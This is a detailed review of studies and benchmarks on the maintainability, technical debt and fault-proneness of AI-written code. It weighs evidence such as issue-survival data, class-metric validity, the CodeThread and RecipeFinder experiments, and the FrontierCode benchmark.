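*Debt Behind the AI Boom* follows individual issues to see whether they are later fixed, which project totals can't show. The researchers collected 302,600 commits signed by five AI tools in 6,299 repositories. They counted an issue as introduced by a commit if a code checker reported it only after the commit, on a line the commit had changed. They then looked for the same issue in the repository's latest version.

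Researchers found 484,366 introduced issues, 89% of them code smells. About 9% of commits introduced issues, and those commits added an average of 17.5 each. Of the issues the researchers could track, 22.7% were still present.

| Time since the AI commit | Issues tracked | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |
| 3 to 6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| 6 to 9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
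| More than 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |

Nearly four fifths of the newest issues were already gone, and the share was about the same for issues three times as old. If developers removed issues at a steady rate, a smaller share of the oldest ones would remain. The most likely explanation is that most issues disappear within weeks and the rest tend to stay. The study did not observe this directly; it is an inference, because the four groups contain different commits.

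An issue counts as "gone" if a developer fixed it, but also if a developer deleted or rewrote the whole file. The researchers searched every branch of each repository, including work in progress, so some issues may never have reached the main version. When they checked a sample by hand, about 15% of the survival labels were wrong.

The number of surviving issues passed 100,000 by February 2026, which the researchers describe as growing debt. But about half of the commits were less than three months old, so the total rose mainly because people were using AI more. The same AI commits removed slightly more code smells (439,817) than they introduced (432,748), although they added more security and correctness issues than they removed.

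Most of these smells are minor, such as unused variables or code that catches every kind of error indiscriminately. The checkers don't detect problems in a project's architecture, so a codebase could lose thousands of unused variables while its largest class keeps growing. The study has no human baseline. Earlier research cited in the study found long-lived smells in human-written code as well, so 22.7% could be higher or lower than the human rate.

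### Industry data on 623 million changes

GitClear and GitKraken, two companies that sell tools to software teams, analyzed 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) reports these main trends.

| | Change since the start of the period |
|---|---|
| Blocks of five or more repeated lines | +81% |
| Code that enables errors to pass unnoticed | +47% |
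| Calls from new code to other functions | −35% |
| Code that developers moved, a sign of reuse | −70% |
| Changes to code untouched for over a year | −74% |

When an agent writes a new feature entirely from scratch, duplication rises and the old code stays unchanged. Bill Harding, GitClear's chief executive, describes teams finding five slightly different versions of the same thing.

However, the figures compare periods, not AI code with human code, so they show only that the changes happened while AI use was growing. AI-assisted commits made up about a quarter of the total. If they were of ordinary size and never moved any code, and other commits stayed the same, moved code would have fallen by only about 25%. For it to fall by 70%, AI-assisted commits must have been much larger than the others, many of the remaining commits must have contained unlabelled AI code, or developers must have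 moved less code for other reasons. Similarly, AI-assisted commits of ordinary size would need more than four times the usual duplication to cause an 81% rise by themselves.

Comparing heavy AI users with other developers doesn't isolate the effect of AI. GitClear's *Atlas of Developer Analytics* summarizes research from January 2026 in which the heaviest users produced 4 to 10 times as much lasting code as people who used no AI, and 9 times as much code that they soon rewrote. GitClear attributes part of the difference in output to which developers choose to use AI most.

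Software Improvement Group's *State of Software 2026* (2026) reports that AI-generated code scores lower on maintainability than human-written code, and that the gap is wider in larger codebases. Because the report compares codebases of different sizes, it doesn't show whether the gap widens as a single codebase grows. Software Improvement Group is also a consultancy that sells code assessments, so it benefits when clients worry about their code.

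### A planned comparison across releases

None of this research follows an AI-written and a human-written version of the same project over many releases. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* describes a plan to do so. It was published in September 2026 as a registered report, which gives a study's methods and hypotheses before the researchers collect results.

The researchers will start from a dataset of 450 established projects with 63,586 releases. They will select issues that developers resolved before 2021, restore each project to its state just before the fix, and ask an agent to resolve the same issue without access to the project's history. The agents will use the open-weight models GLM-5, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K2.5. The researchers will then measure both versions with code checkers and compare how quickly technical debt rises from release to release. They expect debt to rise faster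 with the agents' fixes.

The 2021 cutoff provides a human baseline with almost no AI code, which the Cursor study and the GitClear data lack. But fixes that old may be in the models' training data, so the models could reproduce human solutions from memory. Each agent also starts from the human version of the project, so it never builds on its own earlier fixes. The study could therefore show that individual agent patches add more debt than human ones, but it would miss any difference caused by agents extending their own poorly structured code, as in SlopCodeBench.

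## Whether class metrics and smells predict faults

A program with poor coupling or complexity scores may still run for years without failing. To conclude from such scores that AI-written software will be less reliable, we need several further claims to be true. For coupling, they are:

1. The score measures coupling and not something else.
2. In human-written code, classes with higher coupling have more faults, which are mistakes that can make a program fail.
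3. Coupling helps to cause those faults, so reducing it would prevent some of them.
4. The same relationship holds in AI-written code.

The usual explanation for the link between class metrics and faults is that a class's structure affects how much mental effort people need to understand it, and people make more mistakes in code they struggle to understand (El Emam, Benlarbi and Goel, 1999, *The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-oriented Metrics*).

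### Do the metrics measure what they claim to?

In *Assessing the Construct Validity of Object-Oriented, Class-Level Code Quality Metrics*, Arif, Kuutila and Ralph (September 2026) tested 63 metrics from the tools Designite, JHawk and Understand. They used factor analysis, which finds groups of metrics that rise and fall together and treats each group as a sign of one underlying property. Two metrics of cohesion, for example, should end up in the same group. They identified the groups in 1,279 classes from Apache Maven, a program for building Java software, and then checked them on 22 other Java projects.

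Only 24 of the 63 metrics clearly measured what they were supposed to. Ten matched no property, ten matched the wrong one, and ten matched only weakly in the second check. The other nine overlapped so closely with other metrics that the analysis couldn't judge them. Several of the problems involve metrics that are common in studies of AI code:

- **LCOM.** LCOM2, the version that compares methods in pairs, followed class size instead of cohesion. It did not correlate strongly with LCOM5, the Henderson-Sellers version, although both are supposed to measure the same thing.
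- **CBO.** Understand's CBO belonged with measures of how many classes a class uses, and JHawk's with measures of how many classes use it.
- **DIT.** Designite's values had a correlation of only 0.27 with JHawk's and 0.33 with Understand's.
- **RFC.** Understand's version did not fit any of the properties.

LCOM2 tends to rise with class size because it takes the number of method pairs that don't share a field and subtracts the number that do. Suppose a third of the pairs in a class share a field. A class with four methods has six pairs, so it scores 4 − 2 = 2. A class with ten methods has 45 pairs, so it scores 30 − 15 = 15. The larger class looks much less cohesive even though the proportion is the same.

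Arif and colleagues recommend measuring a property with a weighted combination of metrics rather than any single one. But they acknowledge that the three cohesion metrics that passed may agree only because their formulas are similar, since all three are variants of LCOM. They also left out WMC, because it is a sum of values for individual methods, and didn't test CK, the tool behind the Kalah results. Their findings therefore don't invalidate those results, but they mean a reported difference in "cohesion" could be a difference in length.

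A metric that measures the wrong property can still predict faults. If long classes have more faults, LCOM2 will predict them simply because it increases with class length.

### Faulty classes in eight student projects

The classic evidence that class metrics predict faults comes from *A Validation of Object-Oriented Design Metrics as Quality Indicators* (Basili, Briand and Melo, 1995; journal version 1996). Eight student teams at the University of Maryland each wrote a C++ system for the same imaginary video rental business. Experienced professionals then tested the systems, and the researchers recorded which of the 180 classes contained the faults.

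Five of the six Chidamber and Kemerer metrics helped predict which classes were faulty. Classes with higher coupling, deeper inheritance or a higher RFC were more likely to have faults. The link was weaker for WMC, which in this study was the number of methods. Classes with more subclasses had fewer faults, which the researchers attribute partly to students reusing such classes unchanged from libraries. LCOM did not help predict faults, and it was zero for most classes because its formula sets negative results to zero.

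The researchers then built one fault model from the class metrics and another from traditional code metrics, such as nesting depth and the number of function calls.

| | Class metrics | Traditional metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Classes flagged, out of 180 | 80 | 112 |
| Faulty classes found, out of 58 | 48 | 51 |
| Faults in those classes, out of 268 | 250 | 231 |

With the class metrics, a team could have inspected fewer than half of the classes and covered 93% of the faults. However, Basili and colleagues evaluated each model on the same classes they had used to build it, which usually makes a model look better than it would on new code. The first model also included how much of each class the students had reused, so its performance doesn't reflect the metrics alone. Neither model adjusted for the number of lines in a class.

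### Longer classes have more faults

Here is an invented example of what can go wrong without that adjustment.

| | Ten short classes | Ten long classes |
|---|---|---|
| Lines in each class | 100 | 500 |
| CBO of each class | 3 | 12 |
| Total faults | 2 | 10 |
| Faults per class | 0.2 | 1 |
| Faults per 1,000 lines | 2 | 2 |

The highly coupled classes have five times as many faults per class, but they are also five times as long and have the same number of faults per line. Length alone could therefore explain the whole difference, yet a study that ignored size would report a strong link between coupling and faults. Size is a confounder here, a third factor that creates or exaggerates a link between two others. It could also confound the smell counts that rose with program length in Zhu and colleagues' applications.

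Every long class among these 20 is also highly coupled, so we can't conclude from them that coupling is harmless. To separate the effects of length and coupling, we need some long classes with low coupling and some short ones with high coupling. El Emam and colleagues give an invented example with 220 classes.

| | Faulty, with high coupling | Faulty, with low coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Large classes | 90 of 99 (91%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
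| Small classes | 1 of 11 (9%) | 9 of 99 (9%) |
| All classes | 91 of 110 (83%) | 19 of 110 (17%) |

Overall, highly coupled classes are almost five times as likely to be faulty. Among classes of similar size, coupling makes no difference.

The researchers then looked for the same pattern in 174 C++ classes from a telecommunications framework. Its users had reported failures that developers traced to 192 faults in 70 of the classes. The table shows the factor by which the odds of a fault change when a metric rises by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation between classes. A factor of 1 means no link.

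| | Correlation with lines of code | Odds multiplier, ignoring size | Odds multiplier, adjusted for size |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMC | 0.88 | 1.74 | 0.80 |
| RFC | 0.88 | 1.84 | 0.73 |
| CBO | 0.46 | 1.39 | 1.02 |
| LCOM | 0.24 | 1.33 | 1.11 |

After the adjustment, no metric had a statistically significant link with faults, while size itself multiplied the odds of a fault by 1.9 to 2.8. Adding the identity of each class's main programmer to the analysis didn't change this conclusion. In the earlier studies that El Emam and colleagues reviewed, WMC and RFC predicted faults most consistently. Of the metrics here, these two also correlate most strongly with length, so they may have predicted faults largely because they reflected class size.

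The CBO result is more informative than the WMC result. With a correlation of 0.88 between complexity and length, few classes are complex but short, so 174 classes may be too few to detect a separate effect of complexity. Coupling varies more independently of length, and its link with faults still almost vanished after adjusting for size. However, these results come from one system. When the researchers reanalysed data from another system, with 32 classes, several measures taken from early design documents did predict faults after the same adjustment.

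Inheritance depth was not linked to faults in the telecommunications framework, with or without the adjustment. Some earlier studies had found more faults in deeper classes, while others had found fewer or no difference. In one system where deeper classes had fewer faults, the developers had deliberately put most of the functionality near the top of the inheritance tree. The flat inheritance in AI-written Kalah programs is therefore not evidence that they are more or less reliable.

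### Should studies adjust for size?

Evanco (2003), in *Comments on "The confounding effect of class size"*, objects that a confounder must come before the factor whose effect it distorts, and that size does not come before these metrics. Suppose a programmer makes Kalah's `Board` class also save games and update the display. This connects `Board` to more classes, and the code that uses them makes `Board` longer. If the extra length leads to faults, coupling is part of the cause, and adjusting for size hides some of coupling's effect.

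In *Does class size matter?*, Tahir, Bennin and colleagues (2021) examined 23 open-source and industrial systems and estimated how much of each metric's link with faults depends on class size. Of seven metrics, only CBO, which measures coupling, had a link that consistently depended on size. Results for the others varied between systems, so the complete disappearance of every effect in the telecommunications framework is not a general rule. The method can't show whether coupling makes classes longer or longer classes need more connections, because both would produce the same pattern.

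If long, highly coupled classes contain most of the faults, a team that only wants to find them should inspect those classes first, whatever the cause. *Validating Object oriented Design Metrics* (2000) estimates that choosing classes this way would reduce costs after release by 42%, but the figure comes from a cost model, not from a company that tried it.

It matters much more to a claim that one design is more reliable than another. If only length mattered, splitting the ten 500-line classes in the first example into fifty 100-line classes would reduce the faults per class from 1 to 0.2, but the program would still have 5,000 lines and 10 faults. The high concentration in AI-written Kalah programs would then have no effect on how many faults they contain. It could still make them harder to change, as El Emam and colleagues draw a conclusion only about faults, not maintenance effort.

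### Smells and the time it takes to change code

Sjøberg, Yamashita and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying the Effect of Code Smells on Maintenance Effort*, measured that effort directly by recording how long six professional developers they had hired spent on every file. The developers worked on Java systems that four companies had independently written to do the same job. Each developer spent three to four weeks on three maintenance tasks.

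Sjøberg and colleagues found that none of the 12 smells they studied significantly increased the time spent on a file after adjusting for the file's size and the number of changes made to it. Those two factors accounted for almost all of the variation the statistical model explained. One smell, a class that rejects much of what it inherits, was linked to less effort. The researchers suggest that reducing the amount of code and the number of changes may save more work than removing smells.

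Evanco's objection applies here too. Some smells add time because they force people to make more changes, as the hard-coded 6s and 13s do in the careless one-class Kalah. An analysis that adjusts for the number of changes could miss much of this extra time. The result is better evidence that smells don't slow down each individual change than that they add no time overall.

More recent evidence gives somewhat more support to smells as predictors of faults. *Code Smell Severity in Predictive Modeling*, a review of 38 studies, mostly from 2010 to 2025, finds that design smells predict faults more consistently than smells inside methods do, and that models that include a smell's severity generally do better than those that record only its presence. Results for measured maintenance effort remain inconsistent when studies account for confounders.

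In Sagenschneider's test, detectors agreed with human reviewers much more about long methods than about god classes. Tools therefore find long methods more reliably, but these have a weaker link to faults than god classes do. This complicates comparisons of AI-written and human-written code, and most studies of short AI-written programs can't measure design smells at all.

A link between design smells and faults wouldn't prove that the smells cause the faults. *On the diffuseness and the impact on maintainability of code smells* points out that a class may be both smelly and fault-prone because it plays a central role or implements something difficult. In Kalah, the class that handles sowing and captures would probably be the longest and have the most faults in any design. The paper recommends following the same class over time to see whether faults become more common after a smell appears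 or less common after someone removes it.

### Would the same patterns hold in AI-written code?

Studies of AI-written code rarely check whether their metrics predict faults or maintenance effort. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (Garousi, Aliyeva and Tüzün, March 2026) reviews 24 studies, 12 of which examined maintainability or internal code quality. Those 12 typically inferred maintainability from smells, estimated technical debt and violations of coding rules, rather than from the work of maintaining the code. The review excluded results about repair effort and development time, so it may understate the direct evidence. Still, the standard method for AI code is to infer maintainability from code structure, an inference that Sjøberg and colleagues questioned for human code.

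Fault models often don't transfer well even between human projects. Tahir and colleagues found that different systems had different patterns of metrics and faults, and they recommend testing the effect of size on each new dataset. A model fitted to human code may transfer even less well to AI code. AI code may have a different mix of metric values, in which case the thresholds would need recalculating. Its faults may also have different causes, in which case new thresholds wouldn't help.

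Garousi and colleagues suggest that faults in conventional development come from people's errors in requirements, design, coding and integration. With AI, faults can also come from an unclear prompt, a model that lacks context about the project, or a hurried reviewer missing a mismatch between what the developer meant and what the model produced. The researchers based this account on existing literature and their own experience before they began the review, so it is a hypothesis, not a finding of the review.

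Such faults can occur in simple code. The short version of `readMove`, which accepts a move from an empty house, has three lines and a cyclomatic complexity of 1. A model that predicts faults in long, complex and highly coupled code would rate it as very safe. The fault is a missing check, which none of these metrics can detect.

Missing code also makes it harder to adjust for size. Suppose human-written programs have 2 faults per 1,000 lines. At that rate, we would expect 2 faults in a 1,000-line human program and 1 in an AI program that does the same job in 500 lines. But if the AI program is shorter because it omits three necessary checks, it has at least 3 faults, even though its length predicts only 1. This is a realistic concern at least for the older models in Improta and colleagues' benchmark, whose short functions probably left out some checks.

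The psychological explanation also needs some revision, because it assumes that whoever writes or changes a class has to hold its connections in mind. A language model may make mistakes on different structures than people do, so high coupling might cause more or fewer mistakes when a model writes the code. But a person who later changes that code faces the same mental burden as with any other code. Coupling could therefore be a poor predictor of faults in an AI's first version but a better predictor of faults that people introduce later.

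*Measuring What Matters in the Age of AI* proposes measuring structure along with outcomes such as how often changes fail, how long it takes to modify code after something breaks, and how much effort reviewers need. It describes these outcome measures as promising but not yet validated for AI-assisted code. Researchers could also use them to test the original inference, by checking whether AI-written classes with higher coupling lead to more failed changes than other AI-written classes of the same length.

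SlopCodeBench partly tests whether code metrics predict trouble when agents are the maintainers. As in the human-written systems, program length predicted trouble better than structure did, but the checkpoints differed in difficulty, which could also have affected the results. Patel and colleagues' experiment avoids this problem by keeping the later change the same.

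## Experiments in which someone has to change the code

### Replacing functions, then building on them

In June 2026 Patel and colleagues published CodeThread, a method in which agents rewrite deleted functions and then make the same change to the human-written and agent-written versions. It starts from a benchmark task with a real project, a request for a bug fix or new feature, and tests that check the result. The agent gets each deleted function's signature, which includes its name and parameters, and a description written by a language model. The agent's version must pass the project's existing tests but still fail the tests for the requested change. The benchmark's tests then determine whether each attempt at that change succeeded.

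The researchers used 1,377 tasks from 78 repositories and four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual consist of bug fixes, FeatBench of new features, and SWE-bench Pro of longer changes of several kinds. The table covers the tasks on which all four models produced a usable first version. Each cell gives the percentage of requested changes that the model completed, first on human code and then on its own code. The task counts are derived from the percentages.

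| Benchmark (tasks) | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (99) | 71.7 / 66.7 | 62.6 / 61.6 | 65.7 / 62.6 | 74.7 / 68.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (32) | 53.1 / 50.0 | 46.9 / 50.0 | 62.5 / 59.4 | 65.6 / 62.5 |
| SWE-bench Pro (259) | 46.3 / 38.6 | 39.0 / 39.8 | 45.2 / 32.0 | 43.6 / 36.7 |
| FeatBench (16) | 50.0 / 56.2 | 56.2 / 43.8 | 62.5 / 56.2 | 56.2 / 56.2 |

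Results on agent code range from 13.1 points lower (GLM 4.7 on SWE-bench Pro) to 6.2 points higher (Claude on FeatBench). FeatBench has only 16 shared tasks, so Claude's gain there comes from a single task. Each difference in the SWE-bench Multilingual row also comes from a single task.

Across all 406 tasks, the models succeeded 51% of the time on human code and 46% on agent code. Claude completed 216 tasks on human code and 191 on its own, MiniMax 217 and 192, and GLM 212 and 173. GPT-5 completed 187 on each.

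The gap was widest for refactoring, which means reorganizing code without changing what it does. The models' success rate on agent code was lower by an average of 8.2 points for refactoring, 6.3 for new features and 4.1 for bug fixes. Only 70 of the shared tasks were pure refactoring, so this ranking is uncertain.

Each model attempted each version only once. Agents often succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so some results would have differed even if both attempts had started from identical code. In 454 of the roughly 2,500 pairs of attempts in the full data, the agent succeeded on one version and failed on the other. The success was on the human version in 64.3% of these, or about 292 to 162. If authorship had no effect, we would expect about 227 each, and chance alone is unlikely to produce such a large imbalance. The net effect is still modest, at about 130 pairs, or 5% of the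 total.

### Which differences predicted failure

Patel and colleagues then used logistic regression to look for features of the code that predicted which version would win a split outcome. This method estimates how each feature changes the odds when the others stay the same. The analysis covered the 405 splits with no missing data. An odds ratio above 1 means the feature favours the human version.

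| Feature | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's first version has higher cyclomatic complexity | 0.92 | 0.53 to 1.61 |
| Agent's first version has higher cognitive complexity | 1.00 | 0.67 to 1.48 |
| Agent's first version has higher Halstead volume | 1.03 | 0.69 to 1.53 |
| Agent's first version has more statements | 0.92 | 0.53 to 1.61 |
| Agent's first version changes input checks or error handling | 1.83 | 1.15 to 2.92 |
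| Later change adds more statements on agent code | 1.88 | 1.02 to 3.46 |
| Other models usually complete the task | 1.42 | 1.12 to 1.78 |

None of the four static metrics measured on the first version helped predict the winner, but the confidence intervals are wide, so moderate effects remain possible.

The human version was more likely to win a split when the agent had changed input checks or error handling, with an odds ratio of 1.83. For example, if the human version won 60% of splits without such changes, it would win about 73% with them.

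The earlier `readMove` method shows how this can happen. The human version throws an exception, Java's way of signalling an error, when a player chooses an empty house. Suppose an agent's version returns −1 instead, and no existing test tries an empty house. The next task is to show a message after an invalid move, and the agent writes code that catches the exception. This code works with the human version, but the agent's version never throws the exception, so the game tries to sow from house −1. Both versions have the same cyclomatic complexity because their conditions are the same.

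A language model, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, labelled these differences. A person reviewed 50 of its labels, and in 48 cases the model had correctly identified whether checks or error handling had changed. Labels from a second model gave a similar odds ratio of 1.70.

Changed behaviour accounts for only a minority of the failures. Patel and colleagues had DeepSeek examine 262 cases where the human version did better and the agent's version differed in more than style. In 86% of these cases, the difference was still fully present after the later change, but it directly caused the failed test in only 54 cases (21%). The researchers have not identified what caused most of the others.

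### Fixed signatures and tests written for human code

Agents in CodeThread make almost no design decisions, because they only fill in functions (3.5 per task on average) that already have names, parameters and a place in a class. In Kalah, for example, an agent could write a different `removeAll` but couldn't leave out `House`. Class structure and inheritance therefore barely vary between the two versions, and the regression includes no measure of coupling, cohesion or inheritance. The regression's null result applies only to size and complexity inside functions, and doesn't show whether a one-class program is harder to extend.

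The tests also favour the human version, because developers wrote them for a project that contained the human code, and they can depend on details that the agent had no reason to reproduce. Returning −1 for an empty house is reasonable if the rest of the program handles it, but it will fail a test that checks for an exception. In one of the study's examples, the human function rejected two lists as arguments, while the agent's function accepted them and returned a result. The agent later changed a different function, and a test that checked for the rejection failed. Other code in a real project might also depend on the rejection, and CodeThread can't separate such cases from harmless differences.

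Some of the changed checks may come from the descriptions rather than the agents' habits. The study prints one description in full, for a function in the astronomy library Astropy. It calls for an error when two inputs have incompatible dimensions, but its four implementation steps don't include one. An agent that followed the description closely could add a check that the human version never had.

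The filter on the agent's first version may also bias the comparison against agents. The researchers drop a first version that already meets the later request, because nothing is left to change, even though such code is arguably the easiest to maintain. They say that agents often met the later request by accident and that most tasks passed the filter. But depending on the model, only 42% to 53% of the eligible SWE-bench Verified tasks reached the final comparison.

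The human code comes from public projects, so the models may have been trained on it and even on the later fix. That would make the human code easier for them to extend for reasons unrelated to its quality.

### Developers extending other people's code

For human maintainers, the most direct evidence is still the experiment that Borg and colleagues ran between October 2024 and January 2025. Developers worked on RecipeFinder, a Java web application of about 2,500 lines with some deliberately awkward code. In the first round, they changed its recipe search to consider time, producing 39 programs with AI help and 37 without. In the second, 75 other developers each received one of these programs and added cost to the search without AI.

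In the first round, the median completion time was 31% shorter for developers who used AI. The researchers gave AI to people who already liked working with it, so this comparison was not randomized. The second round was randomized, so it is better evidence about the code itself.

| Second round | Code written with AI help | Code written without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 40 | 35 |
| Median time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
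| Average CodeHealth, from 1 to 10 | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Median test coverage | 70% | 70% |
| Average self-rated productivity, from 1 to 5 | 3.95 | 4.06 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. CodeHealth is a score that CodeScene calculates from code smells, with 10 as the best. Borg works for CodeScene, so the company has an interest in the choice of measure. Test coverage is the share of lines that the tests run.

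The median time was 37 minutes shorter for the AI-assisted code, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 90 minutes shorter to 38 minutes longer, so AI could have made the code much easier to change, made no difference, or made it noticeably harder to change. The researchers wanted 128 developers in the second round but had 75, which gave them a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17% chance of detecting a small one.

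The working times are imprecise. Nearly half of all participants were interrupted or took breaks, so the researchers asked many of them to estimate their time to the nearest half hour. The instructions also didn't specify the expected quality, so some participants spent hours improving the existing code while others did the minimum.

Borg and colleagues also used a Bayesian analysis, which combines the data with an explicit starting assumption. They estimated that the next developer needed 13% less time to change code from habitual AI users, with a plausible range of 46% less to 33% more. The probability of any time saving was 76% with a neutral starting assumption and about 38% with a pessimistic one. The data are too weak to settle the question, because the result depends so much on the starting assumption.

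The same analysis found a more consistent improvement in CodeHealth for code from habitual AI users, but the improvement was only 0.1 points on the ten-point scale, which a maintainer would be unlikely to notice.

### Smells before and after the second change

CodeScene found 14 code smells in the original RecipeFinder. After the first round, the AI-assisted programs averaged 16.5 and the others 15.5. Duplication accounted for most of that difference, averaging 3.8 cases in the AI-assisted programs and 3.1 in the others. But the median number of duplication cases was two in both groups, and one AI-assisted program had 36, so a few programs explain much of the gap.

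The search method had one prominent smell, a series of separate nested blocks that CodeScene calls a "bumpy road". AI users removed it in 72% of programs, compared with 46% for developers without AI. Some of the others had only moved the awkward code into a new method.

The developers without AI moved an average of 1.9 methods from one class to another, while AI users moved 0.2. The median was zero in both groups, so the difference again comes from a minority of participants. It still fits the Kalah results, in which models divided the program among classes less thoroughly than students did.

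In the second round, 55% of the developers who received AI-assisted code made an existing complex method worse, compared with 31% of the others. They typically did so by adding a branch for cost to a search method that already had several branches. The others created complex methods from scratch more often, so the totals were close, at 0.75 new or worsened complex methods per developer for AI-assisted code and 0.68 for the rest. The developers with AI-assisted code also removed more complex methods.

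The second task was also too small to be much of a test of the code's design. Developers added a median of 57 lines to the AI-assisted code and 80 to the other code, and one participant thought fewer than ten were necessary. Poorly arranged classes might make a larger change much harder without affecting one this small.

### Cleaner and messier copies of the same repository

CodeThread compares code by different authors, whereas *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026) deliberately varies how tidy the code is. Trivedi and Schmitt made two copies of each of six Java and Python repositories, with the same behaviour and dependencies but different numbers of SonarQube issues.

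An agent made a worse copy of each of three clean repositories by duplicating logic, merging helper functions into the code that called them, and adding unused code. An agent also made a better copy of each of three messier repositories by working through SonarQube's list of issues. After each round of edits, tests checked that the program still behaved the same.

The researchers then wrote 33 tasks for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the model Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most tasks led the agent into the parts of the code that differed most between the copies, but six were controls involving identical parts. Each task description covered only what the program should do, so the agent had to find the right files itself. It attempted every task ten times on each copy, for a total of 660 trials.

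| | Cleaner copy compared with messier copy |
|---|---|
| Share of hidden tests passed | 91.3% against 92.1% |
| Tokens read | −7.1% |
| Tokens written | −8.5% |
| Returns to a file already edited | −34% |
| Different files opened | +3% |

The agent was about equally successful on both copies, but it did less work on the cleaner one. The most consistent result was that it went back to files it had already edited less often in all six repositories, with drops of between 7% and 69%. Trivedi and Schmitt interpret going back to an edited file as a sign that the agent is unsure about its earlier edit.

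The token savings are less certain. On the 27 non-control tasks, the agent read fewer tokens with the cleaner copy in 16 and more in 11, a split that could easily occur by chance. The difference per task ranged from 47% fewer tokens to 44% more. On the control tasks, where cleanliness should not matter, the agent still read 3.8% more tokens with the cleaner copy, a rough indication of the noise. The researchers also discarded the 9.7% of trials furthest from the typical result, so the averages leave out some runs with very high token use.

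The average combines two kinds of work that had different results. When a task spanned several modules, the agent read 10.7% fewer tokens on the cleaner copy and returned to edited files about half as often. When the work centred on one very complex method or class, the number of tokens it read hardly changed. Cleaning such code usually meant splitting it into smaller functions, so the agent had to look in more places even though each contained less code.

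Two tasks show when splitting code helps. In Commons BCEL, a library for working with compiled Java code, the cleanup replaced two methods of several hundred lines with short ones that call about ten named helpers each. The agent could search for the helper it needed, and it read 35% fewer tokens. In Genie, a system for running computing jobs, the cleanup added helpers around the central logic but left that logic unchanged, and the agent read 8% more tokens. Both changes could lower a concentration score, but only the BCEL change made the code easier to navigate.

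Both researchers work for SonarSource, the company that sells SonarQube. They chose the repositories, produced the copies, wrote the tasks and used SonarQube to define what counted as clean. SonarSource benefits if its customers believe that clean code saves money on AI. The equal success rate helps the company less, which makes that result more credible. However, over 90% of tests passed on both copies, so cleaner code had little room to improve the success rate.

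The experiment tests whether SonarQube issues make an agent's work harder, whoever wrote the code. Its messy copies don't represent AI-written code in general, because an agent deliberately made half of them worse and the other half were ordinary open-source projects.

### Would a maintainer accept the change?

Tests can show that a change works, but maintainers often reject working changes because they expect trouble later. *FrontierCode*, a benchmark from the AI coding company Cognition, is meant to capture that judgement. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version. Maintainers of 36 open-source repositories wrote its 150 tasks and the rules for grading them, spending more than 40 hours on each task.

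The rules cover six areas: whether the change works, breaks nothing else, passes the project's automatic checks, adds useful tests, stays within the scope of the request, and is well written. The benchmark checks these in different ways. For example, it runs an agent's new tests on the original code, where they should fail, and it uses a language model to judge readability and design against the maintainer's written criteria.

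Some rules are blockers, which a maintainer would insist on before merging the change. If a change breaks a blocker, its score is zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the rules it satisfies.

In one task, the agent has to add a function called `LOG_WARNING` to a C++ project and use it for every warning. Claude Opus 4.8 tended to handle warnings of several lines like this, in simplified form:

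```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n";
std::cerr << "Second line\n";
```

Both lines appear correctly on the screen because `LOG_WARNING` currently sends its text to `std::cerr`, the standard channel for errors. If someone later redirects warnings to a file, only the first line will go there. The maintainer made this a blocker, so the change scores zero. The problem resembles the hidden assumptions in CodeThread, and measures of complexity, coupling and inheritance depth would not detect it.

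Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, adds more repositories, security patches and performance work, along with stricter requirements for design and thoroughness. Compared with version 1.1, the reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines on average. Scores fell for every model shown on both versions:

| | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
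| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |

In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reports a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest in its comparison. The share of the model's changes that would be acceptable to maintainers is at least as high as this score, so at least about half. It can be higher because a change that breaks a blocker scores zero, while an acceptable change can score less than 100%. For example, a model that breaks a blocker in four of ten tasks and averages 80% on the other six scores 48%, although six of its ten changes would be acceptable.

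Automatic checks and language models apply rules that the maintainers wrote in advance, without the maintainers reading each submission, so an unexpected but good solution could fail. To reduce this risk, the people who wrote the first version's tasks tried to write valid solutions that their own rules would reject, and bad solutions that the rules would accept. Outsiders can't easily repeat this check, because Cognition has kept the tasks private to prevent models from training on them. Cognition also sells a coding agent, Devin, and so has an interest in how people measure coding ability.

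Real maintainers' projects are public, so an agent with internet access might find the human solution. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports in *FrontierCode 1.1* that this version gives zero to runs that consult a source containing the solution.

Lu and colleagues do not report how often experienced contributors would satisfy FrontierCode's rules on a first attempt, and maintainers regularly ask people for revisions too. Without this human baseline, a score of 49.1% measures how far a model is from the maintainers' standard, but not whether a human contributor would come closer.

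### Human and agent maintainers

Borg and colleagues found no clear disadvantage for AI-assisted code, while Patel and colleagues found a small disadvantage for code that agents wrote alone. The results may differ because of how the earlier code was produced. In the first experiment, people chose what to accept from the AI and could tidy it up, but in the second, any version that passed the filter went straight to the next step.

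The experiments also measure difficulty differently. Borg and colleagues analysed only developers whose final program passed the tests, so confusing code would show up mainly as lost time. An agent in CodeThread had a limit of 250 steps and three dollars per task, and the tests recorded only success or failure. A person who noticed that `readMove` returns −1 might spend ten minutes adapting to it, while an agent that missed it would fail. There is little sign that more developers gave up on AI-assisted code, which the completion times would not show. Borg and colleagues invited about three people for each first-round program, and in each group roughly a third finished.

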